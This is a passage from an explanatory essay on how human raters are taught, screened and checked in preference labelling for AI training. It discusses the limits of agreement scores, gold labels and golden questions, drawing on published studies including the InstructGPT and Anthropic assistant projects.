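In the spaceship game, conversely, training raters in regret did not change conformity, but the learned reward still improved. The researchers judged the rewards by comparing curves rather than with a statistical test, and the groups were small, so some of this could be chance. Still, the results suggest that a lesson can bring labels closer to the rule the learning algorithm assumes without improving what the algorithm learns. The van's designers discovered this because they could watch it drive, but designers of a chatbot with no such check might have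 seen only that the share of labels matching the rule rose from 54 to 76 per cent.

These rules matter less for chatbots. Most chatbot training compares single answers, and the researchers note that the difference between the rules then largely disappears. They expect their approach to be more useful for systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks.

### Facts, skills, weightings and verdicts

Designers can teach a rater very different things before she sees the rent pair:

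- A fact, for example that one-bedroom flats in this city cost about 1,400 a month.
- A skill, such as how to look up a rent or spot a figure without a source.
- A weighting rule, such as "accuracy counts for more than warmth".
- A verdict, such as "the blunt answer is better" on a similar pair.

Teaching a rater facts or skills changes what she believes about the answers, while teaching her a weighting rule changes how much each quality counts. If she sees only a verdict, she has to guess what belief or weighting would produce it.

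Suppose the imaginary rater with three possible rules doesn't know what flats cost. There is a 30 per cent chance that she goes by accuracy, in which case the two figures look equally good to her and she picks A half the time. Under the other two rules she picks B, so her overall chance of picking A is 15 per cent. Telling her the true rent raises it to 30 per cent. No further fact about rents can raise it more, because the other two rules ignore accuracy. A single verdict that fits only the accuracy rule could then raise it to 79 per cent.

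So designers could treat it as a rough warning sign when a lesson that supposedly contains only facts changes the choices of far more raters than could have been mistaken about those facts. Such a lesson has probably also taught raters how to weigh competing considerations.

Selective facts can change what raters choose. The researchers displayed only true numbers next to the van's paths and never told people to use them. Yet showing the score moved people's choices towards partial return, and showing the regret moved them towards regret, each by about 20 percentage points or more. Showing a number suggests that it matters. Designers who give raters a table of rents, but nothing about how people cope after leaving their friends, hint that they think rent should decide the question.

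Skills are easiest to teach where an outside standard exists. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that corrects people while they mark sidewalk problems, such as missing curb ramps, in street images. A model tracks how someone labels, and the tool offers a correction when the model predicts a mistake. The researchers trained the model on rules of thumb about typical errors, then refined it with labels that experts had checked. With as few as 50 of these labels, it outperformed older methods trained on 20 times as many. In a study with 34 newcomers, the corrections raised precision, the share of marks that were right, by 19.2 per cent without slowing people down. Participants found the help useful mainly when they were unsure.

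The tool can teach a skill because a curb ramp is either there or missing. If Li and colleagues adapted it to the rent pair, the expert-checked labels for tone could only come from people with opinions about tone, and raters would be learning those people's verdicts. STRICT can also teach facts or only verdicts, depending on the task. A worker who is told that a photograph shows a moth learns a fact along with the verdict, but a rater who is told that answer A is better learns only the verdict unless the designers add a reason.

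### Facts about the system in training

Designers rarely teach raters how capable the system is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters' beliefs about the system's capabilities affect their labels, and that more accurate beliefs can lead to better training.

In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If she learns that it often swerves, she should prefer the long road. She wants a quick, safe trip in both cases, and only her expectations of the car have changed.

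The usual regret rule assumes perfect driving after the path ends. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect driver with whatever driver the rater has in mind. They prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent's expected score falls by at most δ / (1 − γ). The discount factor, γ, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a misjudgment of one point can lower the score by up to ten points. The proof assumes noiseless labels, an agent that fits every label, and a world simple enough for the agent to learn each situation separately.

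Simulations in a small grid world mostly fit the theory, with agents usually scoring higher when the simulated rater had accurate beliefs about them. An agent that moved at random half the time averaged −7.36 points when the rater knew this and −8.45 when the rater assumed it was flawless. A flawless agent averaged 7.92 with a correctly informed rater, but only 3.47 with one who believed it moved at random half the time. However, an agent that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 1.47 when the rater knew this and 3.11 when the rater believed it was flawless.

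The researchers also ran a study with people, in which some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal. After quality checks and random removals to make the groups equal, 138 of 259 participants remained, 46 in each group. The analysis used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards caution than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

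The study supports the claim that beliefs about a system can change labels. It doesn't show that true beliefs improved the labels, because the researchers chose the videos to raise or lower confidence and didn't train a car on the results. The evidence for improvement comes from the theory and the simulations.

Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating raters from manipulating them by whether the demonstrations are representative. Designers inform raters when they show unfiltered samples of how the current system behaves, but steer them if they hide its failures. The same standard would work for other facts, including the table of rents. A rater who learns that a chatbot often invents local prices might reasonably prefer an answer that tells the user to check, even if she cares about warmth as much as before.

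### Raters who know what their labels are for

Even without a lesson, raters may change their labels because they know an AI system will learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* summarizes work by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025) as showing that people often do this, and that they sometimes override their own judgment to teach the system norms they consider desirable.

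In the rent example, a rater might enjoy the warm answer more and still mark the blunt one, because she thinks chatbots should learn to be strict about figures. Her label misleads the designers if they wanted to know what users enjoy, but it is what they asked for if they meant to give raters a say in how the system behaves. Designers can't tell from the label whether she marked the answer she enjoyed or the one she thinks chatbots should give, so they would have to ask her.

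Designers can also encourage this way of thinking deliberately. Dandekar and colleagues told even their control group that the survey was meant to improve a self-driving car, because they wanted people to think about how a learning car might behave instead of rating the clips. A rater who has had no lesson may therefore already be answering as a teacher, so her labels may not show what she likes.

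## What agreement among raters does and does not show

When designers have no correct answers to check labels against, they often give the same pairs to several raters and count how often the raters make the same choice. Good instructions can raise this number a great deal, but the rise does not by itself prove that the labels improved.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label, averaged over all pairs when there are more than two raters. On the rent pair, 60 of 100 raters chose B, so two raters picked at random agree about 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). After the lesson about padding, only 30 chose B, and agreement rose to 58 per cent. If 40 had chosen B after the lesson, agreement would have stayed at 52 per cent, even though the majority would have switched to the other answer.

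Some agreement is luck, since two people flipping coins match half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If two raters agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. But if both raters use the same label for nine items in ten, chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so 80 per cent is slightly worse than chance.

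Correcting for chance agreement can make a big difference. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 political science studies and used Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, to measure their agreement. They agreed on 90 per cent of the texts in one study and 88 per cent in another, but alpha was 0.37 in the first and 0.73 in the second. In the first study, fewer than 14 per cent of the labels marked the feature as present, so most of the agreement came from texts that plainly lacked it.

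Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement that comes from shared habits. Suppose two raters always choose the longer answer, and the designers randomize which answer comes first. Each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50 per cent. The raters agree on every pair, so their kappa is 1, even if neither has read the answers.

### Asking for a view and teaching one

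*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a small experiment that shows how strongly agreement among raters depends on their instructions. Sixty people, randomly divided into three equal groups, all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

The researchers asked one group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its members agreed 74 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its members agreed 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, a significant difference (p < 0.001). A control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition. Its members agreed 73 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, about the same as the group giving personal opinions.

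Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive labelling, because it surveys what raters believe. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one belief, which the designers have written into guidelines. In Coyne's terms, the prescriptive approach suits extension, while the descriptive approach suits a project to gather evidence about a population's views. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either better in general. A social media company, for example, needs prescriptive labels because they have to follow its own content policy.

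The rise in agreement from 0.20 to 0.78 shows that the instruction worked, but not that the 20 people with guidelines correctly identified the hateful posts. Another team could have written equally detailed guidelines that defined hatefulness differently, and its raters might have agreed just as often while giving many posts the opposite label. The experiment had no independent standard of hatefulness, and the researchers don't claim it did.

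The meaning of a low score also depends on the approach. If raters are supposed to apply guidelines, disagreement means that someone misapplied them or that the guidelines have gaps, and either problem is worth fixing. If raters are supposed to give their own views, Röttger and colleagues argue that kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is. Some of the disagreement may still come from carelessness, but designers can't tell how much from the score alone.

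The control group matters for chatbot training because many of the instructions given to raters resemble the ones it received. Its members disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave personal opinions, which suggests that they relied on their own views when the definition did not settle a case. Raters who are told only to choose the more helpful answer probably rely on their own views too.

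Nakamura and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewrote one vague set of instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were the researchers themselves and labelled the same texts both times, so they may have remembered some cases or discussed them while rewriting the instructions. But most of the newer language models in the study also agreed more with the humans under the new instructions, which memory is unlikely to explain.

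Designers can get high agreement by giving raters a rule that is easy to apply. If they told raters to choose whichever answer has fewer words, raters who counted correctly would agree. Nakamura and colleagues make this point about counting keywords in political texts. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result, but it usually captures the intended concept badly.

### Five raters and one rule

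The same problem arises when a question does have a correct answer, and in that case we can calculate the damage. Suppose five raters independently answer questions with two options, such as which of two rent figures is right, and each rater is right 70 per cent of the time.

If five raters each pick the right one of two labels 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time, when both are right or both are wrong. The majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, because the other raters usually outvote those who are wrong.

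Now suppose the designers teach all five raters the same rule, and they follow it every time. They will always agree, whatever the rule is. If the rule gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, each rater is exactly as accurate as before, but the majority's accuracy falls from 84 to 70 per cent because all five make the same mistakes. If the rule is right 90 per cent of the time, the individual raters and the majority are both more accurate than before.

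In practice, raters who are taught a rule rarely follow it perfectly, so the table includes a case in which each rater applies the rule to a random half of the questions and judges the rest independently.

| What the raters do | Each rater is right | Two raters agree | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 70% | 58% | 84% |
| Follow a 70% rule half the time | 70% | 69% | 75% |
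| Always follow a 70% rule | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Always follow a 90% rule | 90% | 100% | 90% |

In the second row, agreement is up by more than ten points, but the majority is wrong more often. A designer who saw only the agreement column would think the project was going well. She also couldn't tell the last two rows apart, although one lesson was harmful and the other useful.

Agreement is a good guide to accuracy only if raters make their mistakes independently. In that case, 58 per cent agreement implies that raters who do better than chance are right 70 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent agreement implies that they are right 90 per cent of the time. When designers teach all the raters the same thing, the raters' mistakes are no longer independent. Agreement is therefore least trustworthy as a measure of accuracy just after this training, which is when designers are most likely to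 check it.

How accurate the rule must be depends on how many labels the designers buy for each pair. If they use one label, as Ouyang and colleagues mostly did, any rule that is right more than 70 per cent of the time improves on it. If they take the majority of five, the rule has to beat 84 per cent. For the question of whether warmth should outweigh brevity, nobody could fill in the accuracy columns, only the agreement column.

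### The case for measuring agreement anyway

Agreement is still useful. If two raters applying the same guidelines agree no more often than chance, at least one of them is contributing almost no information, and a reward model can't learn much from their labels.

Carelessness lowers agreement. If two raters would agree on every pair when paying attention, but each clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs, they would agree 82 per cent of the time. If random clicking fell to a twentieth of the pairs, agreement would rise to 95 per cent and the labels would be better. Training that gets raters to read both answers to the end could have this effect without telling them what to prefer.

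Even prominent critics of agreement scores use disagreement to find bad workers. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had 10 to 15 or more people label each sentence in a set of medical texts. They removed the least clear sentences, so that nobody would look bad merely for getting a confusing batch, and then compared each worker with the rest. They classed a worker as low quality if she consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally agreed with no other worker. They report that these measures are more than 90 per cent effective.

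The second condition is sensible because a person who clicks at random has no reason to match anyone in particular, whereas a minority who prefer blunt answers would tend to match each other. A simple agreement threshold could exclude both. But the method could still flag a careful person whose view nobody else in a small group shares.

### How instructions can perfume a score

Aroyo and Welty mainly argue that the field relies on seven "myths" about human labelling, including that every example has a single correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that more detailed guidelines help. In their experience, designers who see low agreement add rules for the troublesome cases, which does remove the disagreement. But Aroyo and Welty think this only amounts to "perfuming the agreement scores", because workers have to make choices they may not believe in.

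Their best example comes from a project that labelled relations between people and places. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". The guidelines required workers to assume that geographic relations are static, so they were supposed to mark Lewinsky as located in the capital, although on one clear reading she had just left it. Workers who followed the rule would all agree on a label that many readers would reject.

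Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. A one-bedroom flat in a given city has a typical rent, whatever the raters think. Their objection is also weaker when the designers openly want their own policy applied, since the rule is then meant to settle borderline cases. It is strongest when designers write a rule to end an argument and then cite the resulting agreement as evidence that the rule was right.

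Raters can also agree because they picked up something the designers never meant to teach. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 sets of test questions for language models. The makers of these sets had hired people to write the questions and shown them examples, typically about eight. On average, 73 per cent of the examples for a set shared one obvious pattern of words, and about 61 per cent of the questions people then wrote had the same pattern. For questions about how long events last, all three examples used the words "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the questions people wrote, although there are many other ways to ask.

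To test whether the pattern simply reflected the task, the researchers used two of the datasets to compare questions from people who had seen examples with questions from people who had not. The pattern was much rarer without examples. Showing more examples didn't reliably solve the problem. In five datasets with relatively large numbers of examples, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions.

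These people were writing questions rather than judging answers, so the percentages don't apply to preference labels, but the same mechanism easily could. If the preferred answer in all ten worked comparisons opens with a friendly sentence, raters may start to reward friendly openings, and they will then agree with each other. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that even defining some objects in more detail than others can make those objects seem more important. It advises trainers not to mention the theories that the labels will test or the results they expect.

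A shared pattern is hard to notice if the designers collect their test data in the same way as their training data. Parmar and colleagues found the patterns about as often in the test questions as in the training questions. When they trained smaller models only on questions with the pattern, the models averaged 56 points out of 100 on test questions that also had it, but 42 on the rest. For larger models, the averages were 55 and 50. These models are old, and the gap may well differ for current ones, but a test set full of the same pattern would hide this weakness in any model that had it.

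They recommend giving each worker a different random sample of examples from a large, varied pool. For preference labelling, this might lower agreement but improve the labels. Each rater would pick up different accidental patterns, so a majority vote could cancel some of the resulting errors, as it did for the five independent raters.

### Same label, different reasons

Raters can also give the same label for different reasons, as when one picks answer A for its rent figure and another picks it because it is short.

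Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, measured how often this happens in a different task. Two people read 200 sentences from news articles and marked which of 12 guidelines applied to each, without knowing which guidelines counted towards "subjective" and which towards "objective". The researchers then worked out the labels from these choices. The two people chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but their choices led to the same label for 66 of these. For 58 of the 66, they chose no guideline in common.

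Another pair labelled the same sentences in the ordinary way. They said they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult cases. Their labels agreed about as well as the first pair's, so no one could have told from the score that they had mostly stopped looking at the guidelines. They may still have been following the guidelines from memory, but the labels don't show whether they were.

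With only two people in each pair, the exact proportions are weak evidence. The method is more useful, because it lets designers see whether raters agree for reasons that will also apply to new material. But choosing guidelines took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling. Ruggeri and colleagues also warn against having raters give both a label and a guideline, because they might decide on the label first and then find a guideline to fit.

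Raters may also agree because they want to keep their jobs. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling. They argue that workers in insecure positions often give the answer requesters seem to want instead of an honest one, for fear of losing pay. The review collects themes from other research and doesn't estimate how common this is.

### The dispute over marking essays

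Schools and testing companies debated this decades before reward models existed. They distinguish reliability (whether marks are consistent) from validity (whether marks measure what they are supposed to measure). Researchers were already calling essay tests unreliable in 1912, and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests in the United States, dropped them in 1941.

*Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) describes two ways of giving an essay a single overall mark. The English county of Devon adopted one of them in 1940 for an exam that decided which children went to grammar school. Four teachers independently read each of about 2,500 essays, quickly and by general impression, and the chief examiner averaged their marks. In this "pooled" system, markers get little or no training, and nobody tries to resolve their differences.

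The other system became the most popular in the United States. Organisers give markers scoring guides and sample essays, train them thoroughly, and don't accept large differences between two marks. A senior marker may read the essay to resolve such a difference. Haswell and Elliot call this "adjusted" scoring and point out that people often call both systems holistic scoring, although their rationales are very different and often incompatible.

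The five-rater calculation helps explain why. The pooled system relies on averaging to cancel markers' errors, which requires those errors to be independent, and heavy training would make them less so. The adjusted system depends on a good shared standard, because if the standard overvalues neat paragraphs, every marker will too, and averaging won't correct the error.

Critics suspected that training made markers consistent for the wrong reasons. According to *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, an influential 1984 article by Charney listed peer pressure, monitoring and reading speed among the aspects of training that improve reliability. None of these obviously makes someone a better judge of writing. Markers who have to read quickly while being supervised may well converge on whatever is easiest to see. Huot writes in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study* that measurement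 specialists developed holistic scoring specifically to get reliable scores, and that no scholar of English or composition had a major part in it.

The traditional view is that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If an essay's mark depends mostly on who reads it, the mark can't be a good measure of the writing. Pamela Moss challenged this view in a 1994 article, where she asked whether there can be validity without reliability. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, answered that there can be if reliability means only a statistic such as the correlation between markers, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion someone wants to draw.

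Mislevy's distinction seems right and fits preference labels well. A 60/40 split on the rent pair can be good evidence that users are divided, even though kappa is near zero.

Some of the essay researchers also looked for evidence beyond the marks themselves. Stephen Wiseman, who became Devon's chief examiner and published a study of its system in 1949, thought that testing validity properly meant following the children into grammar school to see how they did. Markers couldn't improve the result of that test merely by learning to agree with each other.

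### Crowds, experts and AI models

Experts can share mistakes too, so comparing raters with experts doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, the crowd scored 81 per cent for accuracy overall and the medical experts 79 per cent. On one relation, "associated with", the crowd scored 87 per cent and the experts 31 per cent. The experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express them. One sentence mentioned the physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked haemophilia as the cause, which is true but not stated in the sentence, while the crowd read the sentence more literally. Expertise was a drawback here because the task was about the wording of sentences, though it would probably have helped in a task about medicine.

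Nakamura and colleagues recently made a broader comparison. For each of their 14 studies, three PhD students (the researchers themselves) and 13 language models labelled 100 texts using the same instructions. They also recruited 165 online workers, who each labelled 20 texts. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the students' average was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. In both groups of studies, the online workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

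The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people did. In the first seven studies, when two of the students agreed on a text, the models matched the third student about 89 per cent of the time. When the two disagreed, the figure fell to 66 per cent. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that designers shouldn't assume a model is wrong just because it differs from a human label.

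That conclusion is reasonable, but similar agreement doesn't prove similar accuracy. All the coders followed the same instructions, so a flaw in them could have led the people and the models into the same errors. One of the 13 models, GPT-5.5, had helped draft the instructions. The models may also share errors because they learned from much of the same text, in which case 13 matching labels would be much weaker evidence than 13 independent opinions. The researchers did compare some of their labels with those of the original coders and of subject specialists, and found no systematic sign of more disagreement with these outsiders than among themselves.

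The risk is greater when people check a model's labels instead of giving their own. Munir and colleagues describe research in which workers tended to confirm a plausible machine suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. Two raters who see the same suggestion may therefore agree with each other and with the model without having judged the answers independently.

Nakamura and colleagues took unusual care to avoid this sort of shared influence. They didn't discuss difficult cases or practise together before labelling, because doing so could have led them to share interpretations that weren't in the written instructions. They accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

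They suggest reporting a range instead of forcing agreement when some texts remain ambiguous after the instructions are as clear as possible. Suppose 15 of 100 texts are ambiguous and 40 of the other 85 get a "yes". The researcher would report that the share of "yes" texts lies between 40 per cent, if all the ambiguous texts count as "no", and 55 per cent, if they all count as "yes". A rule that every doubtful text counts as "no" would improve agreement and produce a single figure of 40 per cent, but that figure would look more precise than it was.

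## Using the designers' own answers to grade raters

Designers can also judge some pairs first and use their own choices, called gold labels, to grade the raters. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, lists this as one of two standard ways to screen raters. The other is to measure how much the raters agree with each other.

The designers label a small sample of pairs, candidates label the same pairs without seeing the designers' answers, and the designers count the matches. They reject low scorers, or correct them and let them try again. Some projects also pick out the best performers as "super raters", according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). The designers then report the average score as a sign that the labels are good. This is now so normal that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses the importance of high-quality labels under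 a heading about agreement between researchers and labellers.

### What a high score can show

Suppose the designers like blunt answers and write a test of 20 pairs of answers. In ten pairs, one answer contains a false figure, and in the other ten, the answers differ only in tone.

One candidate looks up every figure but prefers warm answers. She gets all ten factual pairs right and matches the designers on two of the ten tone pairs, for a score of 60 per cent. Another candidate never checks anything and always picks the shorter answer. He gets five factual pairs right by luck and matches the designers on all ten tone pairs, for a score of 75 per cent. With a pass mark of 70, the designers reject her and hire him, even though he can't spot a wrong rent. Separate scores for facts and tone would have revealed this.

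Teaching raters makes the score even harder to interpret. Imagine that one company prefers blunt responses and another prefers warm ones, and that their answer keys disagree on 100 pairs of responses. Each company teaches its own raters, then tests them on these pairs with its own key. Scores rise from 50 to 80 per cent at both companies, and both announce that quality has improved, although each group's score on the other company's key has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent.

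If the same people write the lesson and the answer key, a higher score shows only that the raters learned the lesson, since a bad lesson would raise the score just as much as a good one. The score is still useful for telling these raters apart from people clicking at random, who couldn't apply the lesson to new pairs.

Screening can have the same effect without any teaching. If 60 of 100 people prefer the warm answer about rent, but the designers hire only those who chose blunt answers on similar pairs, nearly all the labels will favour the blunt answer even though nobody has changed her mind.

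### From examples to an answer key

The OpenAI projects that led to ChatGPT show how this way of measuring quality developed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. Raters from the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs. The researchers sent Scale short instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves, or about 50 for the style tasks. They acknowledged that the written instructions didn't fully define the task, because raters also learned from these examples.

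Scale applied the researchers' standard to most raters indirectly. It taught the task to a few trusted labellers and collected cases on which several of them agreed. It then slipped those cases into the freelancers' ordinary work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Scale sometimes also checked quality against a small number of gold labels from the researchers.

Raters liked the resulting summaries far more than the researchers did, preferring them to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96 per cent of the time. Yet the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles. The researchers suspected that some raters checked mainly for copying, since that is a quick way to check accuracy.

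The raters may not have been at fault. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate.

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who had trained it, because success would show only that the model satisfied those people, whose judgments might not capture what the researchers cared about. The researchers also judged outputs themselves during the project, but they felt uneasy about publishing the results and did so in only one table.

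A year later, Stiennon and colleagues made the researchers' judgment the official standard. They defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible, "according to our judgments", and explained that they hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. Their explanation nearly repeats Coyne's description of the extension role. They defined a rater's accuracy as how often she chose the summary that a researcher preferred, and they fired the lowest performers.

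The researchers' own answers helped determine who gave the labels and which reward model trained on those labels scored best. Raters rated their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. For each rater, the researchers worked out how confident she had to be before they could expect her to agree with them 80 per cent of the time. They then compared candidate reward models using only labels above that threshold.

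### How close the raters came

Raters chose among four outputs in 2019 and between two in 2020, so guessing would produce 25 per cent agreement in 2019 and 50 per cent in 2020. Because the raw percentages aren't comparable, the table also gives each figure with a kappa-style correction for chance.

| Task | Rater and researcher agree | Corrected | Two researchers agree | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
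| Happy story continuations, 2019 | 44% | 0.25 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 38% | 0.17 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 77% | 0.54 | 73% | 0.46 |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38 and 46 per cent for raters and researchers. Its own table lists those as the figures for agreement between raters, so the numbers here come from the table.)

On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 as in 2019, but the raters agreed with the researchers much more. The comparison is rough because the summaries came from different models. Still, the result is what one would expect if closer supervision had taught raters the researchers' standard without making the task less debatable.

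It may seem odd that raters agreed with researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The difference is within the margins of error, which were 2 and 4 points, but it could be real. Suppose the researchers have a usual choice on each pair, and each of them independently makes it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.73 when q is about 0.84. A rater who makes the usual choice with probability p matches a researcher with probability

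pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and this equals 0.77 when p is about 0.90. On these assumptions, the raters applied the researchers' standard more consistently than the researchers did. For extension, that is an excellent result. It doesn't tell us whether the standard was a good one.

The researchers' agreement with each other also varied, from about 65 per cent on the hardest comparisons to 80 per cent on the easiest. It reached about 95 per cent when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion might have revealed errors that some of them had missed, or it might have led them to adopt the most persuasive colleague's view. A gold label written afterwards would not show which had happened.

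One result counts against strict screening even on the researchers' own terms. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labels from workers with poorer agreement, the reward model did not improve. Including less confident labels also worked better than discarding them. Such labels evidently carried some information, which the researchers lost by removing them.

In one part of their project, the raters changed the researchers' minds. Raters preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries. This surprised the researchers, who checked whether it was a mistake. They looked at 143 comparisons, and in 20 of them raters had preferred the opening sentences by a wide margin. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary omitted a key point, and in ten it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers read the raters' explanations and concluded that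 they made sense. So even designers who hire raters to extend their own judgment can learn from them, at least where the designers can check a disagreement against the text.

### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

Ouyang and colleagues chose raters for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75 per cent. They also tested how well candidates recognised and handled sensitive prompts, because they wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups. These aims can conflict, because a candidate who rates an answer lower knowing that some group would object to it may lose marks if the researchers have not noticed the problem.

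The raters who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't design this comparison to test screening, but it doesn't support the idea that selected raters will be more consistent.

The separate group of raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the omitted group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the raters they were trained on. The labels therefore reflected more than a few people's quirks, although all the raters came through the same suppliers.

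Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their own preferences influenced the results, as did those of their raters and of the customers who wrote many of the prompts. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. For most of the project, the customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The researchers said they were not claiming that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

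For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers spot-checked how well raters wrote and how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, instead of filtering raters by agreement, reasoning that good writers would also be good judges. When the researchers later measured their own agreement with the raters, it averaged about 63 per cent, which they called poor.

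With two options, 63 per cent is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. That is disappointing if the raters' job was to reproduce the researchers' choices. If their job was to show what people find helpful, it could mean that researchers and raters wanted different things or that the raters were careless, and the figure doesn't show which. A writing test isn't neutral either, because people who write in a way that researchers admire may share some of the researchers' other tastes.

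These disagreements are largely lost in training. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2020 summarisation project, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant all treated their labels as coming from a single teacher, although raters and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time. They add that almost all deployed systems still do this.

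### Golden questions

Designers can use gold labels on easy pairs to check whether raters are paying attention, without having to settle debatable cases. This is the idea behind golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose such questions and how to pay people for answering them.

In one version of their model, a rater pays attention to a share θ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Let p* be the probability that a fully attentive rater picks a given answer. The actual probability is then

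θp* + (1 − θ)/2

The rent pair would make a poor golden question. If attentive raters choose the warm answer 60 per cent of the time, a rater who guesses will choose it almost as often, at 50 per cent. A pair on which 95 per cent of attentive raters agree is much better for telling attentive raters from guessers.

Liu and colleagues find such pairs with a reward model, which estimates the probability that people will prefer each answer. They keep the pairs whose estimates are farthest from one half. They tested this on six sets of human preferences. In most sets, the model's predictions matched the human label more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of pairs with the most extreme estimates. The researchers suggest that human experts could then check the selection.

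Golden questions should also look like ordinary ones, because raters who recognise them can save their attention for the questions that affect their pay. An experiment with 90 people compared golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The researchers divided people by whether they had answered every check correctly, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining questions. The gap was larger with golden questions, so they identified good raters better. But "accuracy" on preference pairs presumably means matching some earlier label. If so, the experiment shows that people who give the expected answer on easy pairs tend to give it elsewhere too.

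When raters earn a bonus for passing, adding more golden questions can let them pay less attention. Suppose attentive raters get each golden question right 95 per cent of the time, and the bonus requires 80 per cent. A rater who pays attention to a share θ of the questions and guesses on the rest will get 0.50 + 0.45θ right on average, so she needs a θ of about two-thirds to average 80 per cent. If there are only ten golden questions, she should pay attention to more than two-thirds in case she is unlucky. If there are a thousand, luck hardly matters, and she can ignore nearly a third of her work and still expect the bonus.

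Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, with a fixed pass mark, a rater who weighs effort against pay will let her effort fall towards the mark as the number of checks grows. Designers who want a particular level of effort have to adjust the pass mark and the pay as they add questions. The researchers recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since too few would leave the system easy to cheat.

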